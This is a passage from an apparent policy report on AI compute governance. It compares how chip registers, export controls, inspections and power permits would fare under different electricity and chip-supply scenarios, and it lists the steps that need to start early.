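Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the clusters that matter get smaller, searching for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should hold up much better. They can't rule out that, even at today's efficiency, a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

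The efficient chips would all be new, so a chip register that began before their production could record every one of them. If it began later, inspectors would have to search for the small sites. CNAS's plan would work either way, but a halt would probably need the register to begin before production.

Better training methods could also reduce the need for power. That would be worse for regulators, because developers would then need fewer chips as well.

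### If investment collapses and chips are in surplus

Power could also become plentiful because companies cancelled the data centres that were going to use it. Money and customers would then limit AI. Chipmakers take this possibility seriously. TSMC's C. C. Wei has admitted he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and CNAS notes that repeated slumps have cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

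Leverage from scarcity would disappear. Companies would no longer accept inspections in return for priority at TSMC, because there would be no queue. Failed cloud companies would sell used chips, so a buyer whom Nvidia refused could try dozens of other sellers. Exporting to China without a licence would still be illegal, but smugglers would have more chips to choose from at lower prices, and struggling chipmakers would lobby harder for permission to sell. Stopping ASML's deliveries would have no effect while existing machines stood idle.

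Tracking and inspection would still work, because they show where chips are and how they are used, whatever the chips cost. A register would have to cover resales, since bankruptcies would spread chips among many new owners. Governments could also pay owners to sell their chips or move them to monitored sites, as Scher and colleagues suggest. A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, and probably much less in a slump. Developers in need of a rescue might also accept conditions they would have refused in a boom.

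A slump might also make a halt easier to negotiate. Barnett lists investments that assume continued progress among the political obstacles to restraint, and many of those investments would already have failed. But the surplus might not last. Memory companies went from losses in 2023 and 2024 to a shortage in 2026, so a government that abandoned its chip controls during a slump might want them back a few years later.

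### The levers compared

Limits on research depend very little on electricity, so the table leaves them out.

| | Power plentiful everywhere | Only where chips are restricted | Only where chips are controlled | Chips need much less power | Chips in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Chips, later EUV machines | Chips in restricted countries, power elsewhere | Power in restricted countries, chips elsewhere | Chips | Money and customers |
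| Limits on chip numbers | Strong | Strong | Weak against buyers with idle chips | Strong | Weak |
| Limits on chip performance | Weaker | Weaker | Strong | Weaker | Weak |
| Controls on EUV machines | Strong but slow | Strong but slow | Strong but slow | Strong but slow | Weak until demand recovers |
| Permits and grid connections | Weak | Strong at home | Weak at home | Weak | Weak |
| Launch permits | Weak | Useful if launch becomes cheap | Weak | Weak | Weak |
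| Credit and public money | Stronger, as more projects need funds | Moderate | Stronger at home | Moderate | Strong over companies that need rescuing |
| Satellites and power records | Good for large sites | Good for large sites, but miss stored chips | Good for large sites | Poor | Good for large sites |
| Register of new chips | Useful | Useful | Useful | Essential | Useful if it covers resales |
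| Location checks and inspections | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Best-fitting proposal | CNAS: allocation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues: coalition | CNAS: allocation | CNAS: allocation; a halt only if the register comes first | Scher and colleagues: tracking and inspections |

Only the register and the inspections are useful in every column. A government that can't predict which case it will face, or hasn't settled on an aim, should start with those.

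### What has to come first

Some of these steps take years, while officials can take others in weeks. Five need to start before power becomes plentiful:

1. **Talks with rivals.** The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START I treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with hotlines and confidential exchanges about data centres, then giving notice of large training runs, and only later agreeing on limits.
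2. **Monitoring built into chips.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that a capable government couldn't easily defeat. Owners would then need time to install new chips or modify old ones.
3. **A register of new chips.** Officials could set one up fairly quickly, but every month of delay adds to the chips they will have to trace later.
4. **Reporting duties tied to grid connections.** Developers will accept these in return for faster power only while power is scarce. If the duties last for the life of the site, they will still apply after the shortage ends.
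5. **Controls on chipmaking tools, if a government wants them to matter around 2030.** They take two or three years to reduce the supply of chips.

A government that has already drafted the rules can wait to decide on export licences, delivery priorities and conditions on credit, because it can change them within weeks or months. It can also leave the exact training threshold until later, since better methods would soon make any figure chosen now out of date.

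A halt would need some preparation even if governments agreed on it overnight. Scher and colleagues expect officials to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. They don't expect officials to finish registering clusters of 16 until the second year, although their draft gives countries only 120 days to move all of them. Unless governments had done much of the tracking in advance, either the deadline or the cluster limit would have to change.

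### Signs that the choice was wrong

If chips pile up in American warehouses while the government refuses exports to allies, electricity is the limit and the chips should go to countries that can run them. If rents for older chips fall and TSMC has idle lines, the chip shortage is over, and any plan that relies on it needs replacing. A country under export controls whose computing capacity keeps growing as fast as before has probably found smugglers, foreign data centres or a domestic supplier.

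The warning sign for a training threshold is a leading model trained with less compute than the threshold. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this has already happened to any threshold set at 10^26 operations. The warning sign for a limit on pretraining loss would be successive models that become much more capable while their loss barely changes. Warning signs for inspectors would be memory companies reporting that they shipped more HBM than the registered chips could use, or a rise in the number of chips with no known owner.

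A government that waits for proof that it needs a register may get the proof only after untracked chips, or a model that can run on a handful of them, have spread too far to recover. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do.
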